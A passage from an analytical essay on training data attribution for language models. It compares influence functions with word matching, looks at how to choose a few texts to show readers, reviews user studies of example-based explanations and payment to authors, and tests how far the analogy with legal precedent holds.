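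A fundamental objection to influence functions is that they measure changes in a model's parameters, which may not correspond to changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and hardly affected how often it complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples moved them by the same distance, but it then complied about 91% of the time.

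This argument is less persuasive because an influence function uses the direction of the change as well as its size. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, the distance expected if each had moved 0.13 at right angles to the other. Equal distances in such different directions can easily have different effects on an answer.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method selected. On recognising emotions and transforming sentences, the models trained on the examples selected with RepSim did better. This is useful evidence about which examples teach a task, but it doesn't show which examples in the original training shaped a particular answer.

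DATE-LM evaluates methods on three practical tasks, and Jiao and colleagues found that none of the methods was best at all of them. For some tasks, simple alternatives that don't estimate influence at all did as well or better. The tasks measure rather different things:

- In data selection, a method chooses training examples, and the researchers test a model trained on them. This measures how useful the examples are for further training.
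- In toxicity filtering, a method has to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. The researchers did confirm that the unsafe examples as a group made models behave worse.
- In factual attribution, a method has to find texts that contain the evidence for a fact. This measures support, not influence.

The researchers also tried to make it harder for methods to succeed by matching words. In the factual task, they paraphrased texts so that the evidence shared less wording with the query. In a version of the toxicity task, they added examples in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. These look much like the unsafe examples but train the model to do the opposite, and the methods did substantially worse when they were included. A reader of an explanation would face the same problem if a panel showed a refusal as the source of a harmful answer.

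Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, found that gradients from a few well-chosen parts of a model did better on a retrieval benchmark than the full gradient. The other parts may mostly add noise. But the influence formula uses the full gradient, so the benchmark could also be measuring something other than influence.

### Whether different methods find the same texts

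If there are no right answers to compare with, researchers can still compare the methods with one another. This can reveal errors, but it can't prove that a ranking is right. Suppose that two methods each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects. Their correlation with each other must then be at least 0.62:

lowest possible correlation = 0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

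If the correlation between two methods' results is close to zero, at least one of the methods can't be very accurate. Both may still be somewhat informative, though. If each has a correlation of 0.36 with the truth, as LoGRA did, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other will be only about 0.13. Strong agreement is harder to interpret, because methods can share a mistake. Two methods that both give high scores to long documents will often rank the same ones highly, regardless of how those documents affected the model.

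Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with EK-FAC on 100 prompts and 100,000 documents. For OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the two methods' top 100 documents overlapped by 11% on average. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 0.1%, so the methods' results are connected, but most of the documents a reader saw would still depend on the method used. The rankings were almost the same for some queries and had nothing in common for others.

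Agreement with BM25 rose as influence estimates improved. A method that used gradients without curvature shared only 1% of its top 100 texts with BM25. This suggests that part of the disagreement in other studies comes from crude estimates of influence, although EK-FAC's agreement with BM25 was still low.

The agreement between the two methods is also uneven. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among EK-FAC's top 1,000, while 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 were among BM25's top 1,000. In another test, the researchers mixed one method's top 100 documents with 100 random ones and scored them all with the other method. EK-FAC scored a document from BM25's list higher than a random one about 83% of the time, but BM25 did the same for EK-FAC's documents only about 63% of the time.

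This asymmetry is part of the case for Anders and colleagues' suggestion to search with BM25 first and refine the results with an influence function, since EK-FAC often ranks the documents that BM25 finds fairly high too. But by the same numbers, if BM25 keeps 1,000 of the 100,000 documents, it discards about 72 of the 100 most influential ones before the influence function is applied. Even if it keeps 20,000, it discards about 35. The combination is a reasonable way to find some influential texts, but a tool that uses it shouldn't be presented as showing the most influential ones.

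Schoenegger and Roth advise against substituting one kind of method for another. They compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets, then compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents on each of the 35 resulting models.

Correlations between full rankings from different families of methods were low, and practically zero between gradient and embedding methods. The researchers therefore tried an easier test. They took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used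 embeddings.

Even the higher figures don't guarantee that a reader would see similar texts. The researchers fitted the prediction separately for each query, and the fit can be negative. If one method ranks three texts A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the prediction reverses the order and is right every time. The test measures whether two methods contain the same information about the documents, but a panel based on one could show the texts that the other ranked last.

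Schoenegger and Roth could explain some of the disagreements after reading the documents. Many fine-tuning examples contained the same standard instructions, and BM25 often matched examples on those instructions instead of on the task. Gradient and representation methods were more likely to group examples by the behaviour they taught. For example, these methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ended, although the subjects were unrelated.

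The two studies disagree more in their advice than in their results. Anders and colleagues looked at the top of a long ranking and found a small overlap that was well above chance. Schoenegger and Roth looked mainly at whole rankings and random pairs, where most documents have little to do with the query and their order may be mostly noise. They also used fine-tuned models and an approximation of the curvature that needs less compute. Neither study retrained a model to test which ranking was right, so their disagreement doesn't show whether influence functions or BM25 is better.

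The disagreement also makes explanations easier to abuse. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports a convenient claim, such as the claim that a particular publisher's articles did not influence an answer. Influence scores can also be manipulated directly. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed this for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model.

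## Choosing a few texts, and what readers do with them

An influence function can rank millions of texts, but a reader will look at about five of them. Showing the top five can fail even when the ranking is accurate, because the same few texts may come first for every query and the top texts may repeat one another.

### The same outliers for every query

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured the first problem in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They used an influence function to find the five most influential training pictures for each of 10,000 test pictures. The lists had 50,000 places in total but contained only 4,869 different pictures. The model also tended to have trouble with these pictures, giving their labels an average probability of only 0.511.

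A mislabelled or very unusual picture has a high loss and therefore a large gradient. Training on it moves the parameters a long way, which affects the model's predictions for almost everything. Barshan and colleagues correct for this by dividing a picture's influence on the query by its effect on the model as a whole:

relative influence = influence on the query / size of the change in the parameters

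This correction lowers the rank of pictures that affect nearly every prediction, much as TrackStar's unit normalisation does for texts. With it, the 10,000 lists contained about 26,430 different pictures, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.928.

The correction makes the examples more specific to the query, but one reason given for it is questionable. Barshan and colleagues argue that showing users unusual or mislabelled examples "does not inspire confidence in the model". But if a mislabelled picture affected thousands of predictions, users have good reason to be less confident, and a faithful explanation should let them find that out. The outliers did affect the model, at least in a simpler classifier of handwritten digits. When the researchers removed the most influential picture for a query and retrained that classifier, its parameters moved about ten times as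 far as when they removed the picture with the highest relative influence. Barshan and colleagues accept that outliers are useful for debugging a model.

### Texts that repeat one another

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second problem from a classifier that detects spam in text messages. For one message, the four most influential training examples were nearly the same message, all labelled as spam. They show a user that similar messages were spam, but not how the classifier separates spam from other messages.

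The AIDE method sorts influential examples into four groups, according to whether an example supports or opposes the prediction and whether it has the same label or the opposite one. It chooses which groups to show based on what the user wants to know. If the prediction looks correct, AIDE shows supporting examples with both labels. If it looks wrong, AIDE shows examples from all four groups. Within each group, it avoids examples that resemble each other. Sorting by label is difficult for language models, because an answer like "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" has no opposite label, but the idea of showing opposing examples still applies. For instance, a page that gives the year as 1964 would be useful to see next to that answer.

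Repetition also makes the "most influential" group harder to identify. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, a 2019 paper, points out that taking the top-ranked examples gives the most influential group only if a group's influence equals the sum of its members' separate influences. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example in which a straight line is fitted to five points. Removing one point, A, changes the line more than removing any other single point. But the group of three with the largest effect is the three leftmost points, which don't include A. Removing those three makes the line flat. A program that picks one point at a time takes A first, so it never finds this group.

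The two copies of the village newsletter are a similar case. Each has a leave-one-out effect of 0.02, but removing both has an effect of 0.75, so they are very probably the most influential pair in the collection. Showing a reader both would be pointless, though, because they are the same text. The best pair for predicting what the model would do after a deletion can therefore be a poor pair to show a reader. The reader would be better off with one newsletter, a note that there are two copies, and a different text in second place.

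### Choosing for coverage

One way to avoid repetition is to choose texts that represent the other candidates well. The coverage of a selection is a sum over all the candidates:

coverage = sum over the candidates of the similarity to the closest chosen text

Mathematicians call this a facility location problem, after the task of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Suppose that an influence function gives five candidates for the Space Needle answer, with these invented scores:

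| Text | Influence score |
|---|---|
| A. A page about the 1962 fair | 10 |
| B. The same page with a new headline | 9 |
| C. The same page with a paragraph missing | 8 |
| D. A fine-tuning example with a one-sentence answer about the Eiffel Tower | 5 |
| E. A list of world's fairs and their landmarks | 4 |

The three versions of the page have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, 0.3 to the list and 0.1 to the Eiffel Tower example. The list and the Eiffel Tower example have a similarity of 0.2, and every text has a similarity of 1 to itself.

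If there is room for two texts, the top two are A and B, with a coverage of 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 3.3. Text A alone has a coverage of 3.2, so B adds only 0.1. A and D together have a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.3 = 4.1, the highest of any pair that includes A. The reader would also learn more from A and D, since one text probably helped with the date and the other with the form of the answer.

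Coverage alone ignores how influential each text is. Schoenegger and Roth, in their paper on compact explanations, therefore combine the two. They take the 100 top-ranked texts and repeatedly add the one with the highest value:

value of adding a text = (gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1 − λ)

The cost runs from 1 for the most influential candidate to the number of candidates for the least influential. The number λ sets the balance, from 0 (influence alone) to 1 (coverage alone). In the example, once A has been selected, B has a cost of 1.67 and D a cost of 4.33. With λ at 0.5, B scores 0.81 and D scores 0.66, so B is selected and the reader gets the same page twice. With λ at 0.75, D is selected, with a score of 1.12 to B's 0.95. No value of λ is obviously right, and whoever sets it partly decides what the reader sees.

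*DIVINE* (2021) also trades influence against diversity. In its study, 20 people with computer science experience saw the top five training pictures from a collection of clothing photographs. All 20 said that DIVINE's pictures were more diverse than those with the highest influence. This confirms that the method produces more varied selections as intended, but people can notice the variety without understanding the model any better.

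### A score for the chosen texts

Schoenegger and Roth also wanted to measure how good a selection is without retraining. Their selection relevance score is based on how well the gradients of the chosen texts can rebuild the gradient of the query. The rebuilt gradient is a weighted sum:

rebuilt gradient = weight 1 × gradient of text 1 + weight 2 × gradient of text 2 + …

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The score compares the query's gradient with the error, which is the difference between the query's gradient and the rebuilt one:

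score in decibels = 10 × log₁₀ (average squared length of the query's gradient / average squared length of the error)

A perfect copy of the query's gradient would have an infinite score. A score of 0 dB means that the error is as large as the gradient, as it would be if nothing were rebuilt. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Redundant texts should score badly, because a second copy of a text doesn't rebuild anything the first one missed.

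The researchers tested three small models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters each and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion. They fine-tuned each one on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses, using LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters alone. They then ranked a random tenth of the collection for each of 1,000 queries. For the rankings they used DataInf, which approximates influence functions, LESS, which compares gradients, and BM25. These are the average scores for selections of ten texts, in decibels:

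| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten (largest influence, or most shared words) | −22.87 | −22.28 | +22.24 |
| Chosen from the top 100 for influence and coverage, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 | −20.21 | +30.00 |
| Chosen by AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | +22.08 |
| Chosen by DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | +23.77 |
| Ten random texts | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Bottom ten (least influence, or fewest shared words) | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

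For DataInf and LESS, the most influential texts did far worse than random ones, and only the least influential texts did better. The table gives influence as an absolute value, so the top ten can include texts that made the answer less likely. Leaving those out barely helped, with scores of −21.52 for DataInf and −21.81 for LESS. Choosing texts for coverage raised the scores by two or three decibels. The pattern was reversed for BM25, where the texts with the most shared words rebuilt the gradient almost perfectly.

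### What the low scores mean

This result may be less damaging to influence functions than it appears. It suggests that a panel of random texts would be more relevant than a panel of influential ones, but the rule that the weights must add up to 1 has a large effect on the score. Suppose that the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the selection contains a single text, whose weight must then be 1.

| Gradient of the chosen text | Squared length of the error | Score | Score if the weight could be any positive number or zero |
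|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 81 | −19.1 dB | perfect |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.01 | −0.04 dB | 0 dB |

The first text's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's but is ten times as long. The second text is unrelated to the query, and its gradient is at right angles to the query's. The score ranks the second text far higher because its gradient is so short that it adds hardly any error.

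Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment, judging by the published numbers. If the chosen texts' gradients had been no longer than the query's, their weighted sum would have been no longer either, and the score could not have fallen below about −6 dB. An average near −22 dB is possible only if the rebuilt gradient was typically at least twelve times as long as the query's. The low scores are therefore much better evidence about the gradients' length than about their direction. They are consistent with Barshan and colleagues' finding that the top of an influence ranking is full of outliers with large gradients, but they don't establish that a reader would learn less from those texts than from random ones.

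The scores are not a good reason to show the least influential texts either. These texts score −0.14 dB, which means the error is about 3% larger than if they had rebuilt nothing. Showing no texts would score 0 dB, which is better than the average score of every selection strategy that used DataInf or LESS. Schoenegger and Roth say that a selection below 0 dB fails to convey relevant information, but they also defend the order of the scores. They argue that removing the least influential texts is the least likely to change the model's answer, which suits an explanation meant to support that answer. This is a weak reason to show those texts, because removing any irrelevant text is also unlikely to change the answer.

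They also tried other rules for the weights, including some that dropped the requirement to add up to 1 and some with no restrictions. In preliminary experiments they saw no substantial differences in the final rankings, which is the best reply to the objection. When all the weights can be zero, no selection can score below 0 dB, so if influential texts still scored lower than random ones, they really would rebuild less of the query's gradient. However, the paper reports only statistics about the weights from these trials, not the scores, and those statistics tend to support the objection. When the weights had to add up to 1, 99% of the texts got some weight. When the only rule was a ban on negative weights, 35% did, so most texts apparently got their weight because the rule required it and not because they helped.

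The result for BM25 is more reliable, because short gradients can't produce a high positive score. A score of +22.24 dB means an error of 0.6% in squared length, which requires texts that affect the model almost exactly as the query does. Some queries probably had near-copies among the candidates, since many examples in the collection share standard instructions. LESS ranks texts by how closely their gradients match the query's, so it is puzzling that it didn't find the same texts. Schoenegger and Roth don't identify the cause, and say the experiment can't show whether the influence estimates or something else was wrong.

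### A check by further training

To see whether the score has anything to do with the model's behaviour, Schoenegger and Roth trained the models for one more step on each selection, much as in the tail-patch test. They compared the resulting log probability of the original answer with its log probability after one step on the same number of random texts:

support = log p(answer, after a step on the selection) − log p(answer, after a step on random texts)

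The measure itself works. When the researchers trained on the query instead of a selection, the answer's probability rose more than it did for a random text in 98.49% of cases.

The correlation between the score and this support was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB. The researchers conclude that a score above 0 dB is a useful sign that a selection supports the answer. This seems reasonable as a rough filter, but the separate results for each method are less encouraging.

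| Method | Correlation between score and support, for selections above 0 dB |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.48 to 0.53 |
| DataInf | −0.42 to −0.06 |
| LESS | −0.38 to −0.06 |

The ranges cover the three models. For DataInf and LESS, a higher score went with slightly or considerably less support, so the 0.58 must come from BM25's selections and from the difference between BM25 and the other two. On this evidence, using the score to choose between two selections from an influence function would work slightly worse than choosing at random.

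None of this makes the top five a good choice, because the lists overlap and spam messages repeat, as anyone can see by reading the examples. Schoenegger and Roth also say that relevance isn't the same as faithfulness, and that only a study with users could show whether a selection helps anyone.

### Early tests with readers

Such studies are rare, and researchers sometimes use a language model in place of human readers. *LoRIF*, for example, introduces a method for estimating influence and tests whether its top-ranked text is more useful "for human inspection" than that of the older method LoGRA. A language model compared the two methods' texts on 1,000 queries for each of two models. For Apertus-70B, it rated the new method's text much more relevant for 12.0% of the queries and much less relevant for 1.0%. Like the relevance ratings for OLMoTrace, these ratings measure whether a text is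 on topic, not what a person would do with it.

The best evidence about how people respond to such examples comes from classifiers. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed training drawings to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a neural network guesses what it is. Some users saw typical drawings of the thing they had meant to draw, and others saw drawings of other things that looked like their own. When the network had failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw the typical drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable, which is a little worrying because it had just made a mistake. The drawings of other things didn't always improve people's opinion of the network, possibly because they revealed its limitations. The study measured what people felt,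 which may have little to do with whether they could predict the next mistake.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) measured whether people caught an AI's errors in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions an online biography belonged to. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases, the explanation highlighted the features that mattered most. For the other half, it showed the two most similar training examples, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 62.5% of them.

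| Condition | Accuracy, income | Accuracy, profession |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with highlighted features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with two similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With the examples, people did better than either they or the AI did alone. When the AI was wrong, highlighted features made people less accurate than they were alone, whereas the examples did not measurably reduce their accuracy. So examples can do more than raise trust. The study was small, though, and no condition showed people the AI's prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain over working alone may come from the prediction itself.

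According to participants' comments, the examples helped because people took it as a warning when the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases. Chen and colleagues looked at cases where a participant had answered correctly alone and then saw a wrong prediction. Participants kept the right answer in 13 of 15 such cases when the AI had been wrong about both examples, but in only 11 of 23 when it had been right about at least one.

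A panel of training texts next to a chatbot's answer doesn't give this warning. A web page about the 1962 fair comes without a note of what the model would say if asked about it, or whether that would be correct. One could add something similar, by asking the model a question about each text and marking its answers as right or wrong. That would copy the part of the explanation that seems to have worked, which was a record of the model's performance on similar cases and had little to do with influence. (The researchers chose the examples by similarity alone.)

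### Tests with language models

No published study seems to have tested whether showing people a language model's training texts helps them catch its wrong answers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other material shown beside an answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people that varied whether a model's answers to factual questions came with supporting details and with sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The effect of sources is encouraging for any explanation that lets readers look something up, but a source is meant to support a claim, and an influential training text often doesn't.

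*Trust Me on This* (2026) asked people how much they trusted answers from a retrieval-augmented system before and after seeing an explanation. Their trust didn't always match the quality of the answer, and some participants dismissed or overlooked the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

Showing training texts probably helps readers in some cases and misleads them in others. When Simon Willison read a false biography of himself, the page about Matt Hall next to it was an obvious hint that the model had borrowed its wording. But he already knew that the biography was false. A reader who didn't know this might have seen a real web page beside a plausible sentence and concluded that the model had a source. Influential texts could also lead readers to reject a correct answer. The model was right that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but a reader who saw the biography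 of a professor with the same first name might think it was wrong.

A proper test wouldn't be hard to run. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions and showed everyone four correct and four incorrect answers, so that useful trust could be separated from misplaced trust. A similar test of training texts could show one group the most influential texts, another the most similar ones, and a third texts on the same subject that had no measurable effect on the answer. If all three groups trusted the answers equally and caught equally few errors, the panel of texts would not be helping readers judge the answers.

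### What developers want from training examples

Model developers may be the people most interested in training texts. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, personnel and self-driving cars. None had heard of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The two who used chatbots in personnel work were generally not interested in training data. The developers cared about it a great deal because bad data caused many of their problems.

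The researchers then asked 31 people with experience developing models to imagine debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring system. Participants could set a tool to show one to ten training examples and rank them by the effect of removing, relabelling or giving more weight to them.

- They chose ten examples 64% of the time, and nobody ever chose one or two. Ten was the maximum, so some may have wanted more. They said that a group gave a better overview and let them check a hypothesis about the error, as long as it was small enough to keep the work manageable.
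- They were divided about what the ranking should measure, with 39% of choices for extra weight, 38% for removal and 23% for a changed label. What they chose often depended on what they thought had gone wrong.
- Nobody chose the combination that most research has studied, which is the effect on the loss of removing a single example.

The scenarios were imaginary and involved pictures and tables instead of text, so the percentages may not apply to language models. But the preference for groups is consistent with evidence that a single text rarely has a measurable effect on an answer. The preference also means that five texts may be too few for the people most likely to use the explanation. Microsoft's design guidance on example-based explanations lists showing too few or too many examples as a common pitfall, along with using similarity measures that mean nothing to the user.

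Developers looking for bad data want some of the texts that a selection for ordinary readers would leave out. Mislabelled examples and outliers are often the faults they need to fix, and ten copies of a page with the wrong date are a reason to improve the removal of duplicates. Developers can also test what they find. When Ai2 used OLMoTrace and found fine-tuning examples that gave the wrong date for the model's knowledge cutoff, it could remove them from its next model's training data. Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should judge these methods by how much they improve decisions about pretraining. They think influence estimates are particularly valuable for learning why some texts matter, because the texts that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

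The most useful texts for checking a fact are reliable ones that state it, preferably from independent sources, together with any that contradict it. These texts don't have to come from the training data. Liu and colleagues demonstrate OLMoTrace for fact checking, as well as for tracing seemingly creative phrases and mathematical abilities.

### Crediting authors

Some people want to see the texts behind an answer so that the authors get credit or payment. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party stands to gain. A writer who wants to become known as an expert needs readers to see their name next to the answer. A writer who mainly wants to be paid may do just as well from a general licence, which doesn't require tracing individual answers. Users may want to avoid unknowingly plagiarising someone.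 AI companies, publishers and platforms each have an interest in keeping a larger share of the money. Many people are on more than one side, such as authors who want payment for their books but use AI-generated pictures on the covers.

Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single technical solution can serve all of these aims. They propose that the parties negotiate rules for each kind of use, and that researchers then build and test a system that follows them. The parties would have to decide, for example, how to separate a newspaper's discovery, which deserves credit, from common knowledge such as the fact that grass is green. Searching for matching words may be enough to trace some facts, but it can't trace a style of writing. None of this can start until companies disclose their training data, which commercial services currently don't do.

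Payment to creators could be based on influence, which measures what a text contributed. Wührl and colleagues mention a proposal to pay creators according to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. A text's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that text is added, taken over every possible order of adding the texts. For the two copies of the village newsletter, the copy added first raises the probability of the right year by 0.73, and the other raises it by 0.02. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so its share is 0.375, the same as its datamodel weight for random halves of the data.

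However, if the second copy is on a website that took the newsletter without permission, that website gets half of the money. The author's text and the copy have the same influence because the model learns equally well from both. Someone would have to use dates and ownership records from outside the model to establish who wrote the text first.

Choosing a few texts for a reader also conflicts with crediting everyone who contributed to the answer. If 40 journalists independently reported that a bridge had closed, a selection meant to avoid repetition would show one report and something different next to it. That would explain the answer well, but if the same selection decided payment, the other 39 journalists would get nothing. A fair payment system would have to count all 40, including those whose individual influence is too small to measure, so it would need the full ranking and some rule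 for groups. The reader's panel could stay short. A company that used the same five texts for both purposes would be paying people according to how well their writing suits the panel.

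## How far the comparison with legal precedent holds

Researchers often compare example-based explanations with the way courts cite earlier cases. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) trace such explanations to the idea that similar cases deserve similar treatment, so a past decision applies unless the new case differs in an important way. The comparison is attractive because people already accept citations as an explanation of a court's decision. Whether it holds depends on how courts use the cases they cite.

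### How courts use earlier cases

Lawyers argue from earlier cases in two ways. In an argument from precedent, the new case is legally the same as an earlier one, and the court has to follow the earlier decision or show why it doesn't apply. In an argument from analogy, the new case is only similar, and the court weighs the earlier decision alongside other reasons.

No two cases are identical, so a court has to work out which facts matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable. That decision might apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any product that can injure someone if the maker is careless. To decide which, lawyers look for the *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the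 law for which the case is a precedent. Judges rarely state it explicitly, so later lawyers have to reconstruct it from the whole judgment. Similarity also depends on the legal issue, so a knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons but like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery.

A court can also distinguish an earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it by adding an exception to the rule for people who relied on the gift to their disadvantage. The narrower rule must still produce the original result on the original facts. The court can't treat the earlier decision as a mistake unless it has the power to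 overrule it.

In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, lower courts have to follow the decisions of higher courts even when they think those decisions were wrong. The better justification for this is predictability, since people can plan around a settled rule even if it isn't the best one. Equal treatment is a weak reason to repeat a mistake, because wronging one person doesn't justify wronging the next.

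### From decided cases to training texts

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, compare a machine learning system that labels a new case with a court that decides one, because both should keep as closely as possible to the precedents already set. As an argument for example-based explanation, the comparison goes roughly like this:

1. A training text is like a decided case.
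2. A model, like a court, should treat like cases alike.
3. Therefore, the training texts most like the new question explain the model's answer.

Training examples are like decided cases when they come from a bank's loan records, where each row contains the facts about an applicant and a loan officer's decision. A fine-tuning example that pairs a question with an approved response is nearly as close a match. But most pretraining texts don't record a decision. The nearest-neighbour language model splits a web page into thousands of small cases, each made up of the text so far and the next word, but an author who wrote "1962" as the next word wasn't deciding what other people should write.

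It is reasonable to expect a bank to treat like cases alike, because an applicant who is refused a loan can fairly complain if someone with the same finances got one. Nobody is wronged in this way when a model ignores a page with the wrong date. The model should answer that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 fair because that is true, even if the most similar pages in its training data give the year as 1964.

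Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because they describe how a model should behave and an explanation must describe how it did behave. A model can treat like cases alike because it has learned a general method, as the models that calculated slopes apparently had, without depending on the most similar text. Examples also leave people to infer the underlying rule themselves, as Prajescu and Confalonieri note. Two approved loans, for instance, don't show whether the income or the debt mattered.

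### When a past case forces an outcome

The most exact version of the comparison is the theory of precedential constraint, which the philosopher John Horty introduced in 2011. Prakken and Ratsma turned it into a method for explaining classifiers in 2022. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues tested how well it fits real data in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024). They used a version called the result model, in which a new case must get the same outcome as a past case if it is at least as strong for that outcome in every respect. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning.

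A hypothetical bank considers three factors: yearly income, existing debt and missed payments. More income favours approval, and more debt or more missed payments favour refusal. All the numbers are invented.

| Past case | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1 | approved |
| B | 30,000 | 20,000 | 3 | refused |

| New applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Outcome |
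|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pell | 45,000 | 8,000 | 0 | approval, forced by A |
| Mr Quist | 25,000 | 22,000 | 3 | refusal, forced by B |
| Ms Rowe | 50,000 | 15,000 | 1 | not forced |

Ms Pell does better than A on all three factors, so the bank can't consistently refuse her. Mr Quist does no better than B on any of them. Ms Rowe earns more than A but also owes more, so A doesn't settle her case. B doesn't settle it either, because she earns more than B.

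If the bank's classifier approves Ms Rowe, the method produces something like an argument between two lawyers. One cites case A, the other points out that Ms Rowe owes 5,000 more, and the first replies that she also earns 10,000 more. The past cases don't show whether the extra income makes up for the extra debt, so someone has to judge that. Someone also has to choose which case to cite. On three datasets, Prakken and Ratsma's definition of the best precedent left an average of 76 to 106 equally good candidates for each new case. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom and colleagues reduced this to between 2 and 6 by counting the differences and then preferring the case with the most exact matches.

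A single odd decision can make the system contradict itself. Suppose the bank once refused an applicant, C, with an income of 60,000, a debt of 5,000 and no missed payments. That decision requires the bank to refuse all three new applicants, because none of them does better than C on any factor. Ms Pell must now be both approved and refused. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example of the same conflict and concludes that the facts alone leave the right decision uncertain. Judges can at least consider which decision came from a higher court, but rows in a training set have no such ranking.

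Real data contains many cases like C. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the theory to 5,873 records of people arrested in the United States, labelled by whether they reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the records were consistent with the rest. Much of the conflict came from a few unusual records, such as those of a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who didn't reoffend and a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did. Each forced the outcome of more than 4,000 others. When the researchers kept only age and earlier offences and replaced the labels with the predictions of a simple risk rule, the data became fully consistent.

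This is a serious objection to treating training examples as precedents in general. The labels in the arrest records are reports of what people did, not decisions, and one woman's return to crime doesn't oblige anyone else to reoffend. Most of what a language model learns from the web is like this too.

The theory also assumes that each feature always favours the same outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested it on an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Living far away helps the claim if the spouse is an out-patient but hurts it if the spouse is an in-patient. Only 48.5% of the cases were consistent. When the researchers removed the three features without a fixed direction and relabelled the cases to match, all the cases were consistent.

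Loan data suits the theory because it comes in columns, most columns have an obvious direction, and there are two possible outcomes. Free text has none of these properties. For example, the word "Seattle" in a training text may or may not make "1962" more likely, depending on the rest of the sentence. People could label features of each text by hand, but the explanation would then depend on the features they chose.

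Even for loans, the method doesn't reveal how the classifier reached its decision. Prakken designed it in *A Top-level Model of Case-based Argumentation for Explanation* (2020) for models that nobody outside the company can inspect, and accepts that it can't recover how the original decision makers reasoned. If the bank's classifier had approved Ms Pell because of her postcode, and the postcode wasn't among the listed factors, the method would still cite A. The citation would show that the approval was consistent with past practice, but it wouldn't faithfully explain why the classifier approved her.

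### Past decisions in the prompt

Current language models don't consistently follow precedents even when given them. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models a written policy, a borderline request for a refund or a similar claim, and three past requests that were near-copies of the new one. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The weaker past requests included a complaint about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, and the stronger ones included one about a flat with no running water.

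The researchers either changed only the decisions recorded for the past requests or left those requests out. The table gives the percentage of 65 borderline requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved, averaged over repeated runs. Without any past requests, it approved 51.5%.

| Past requests | Recorded as approved | No decision shown | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
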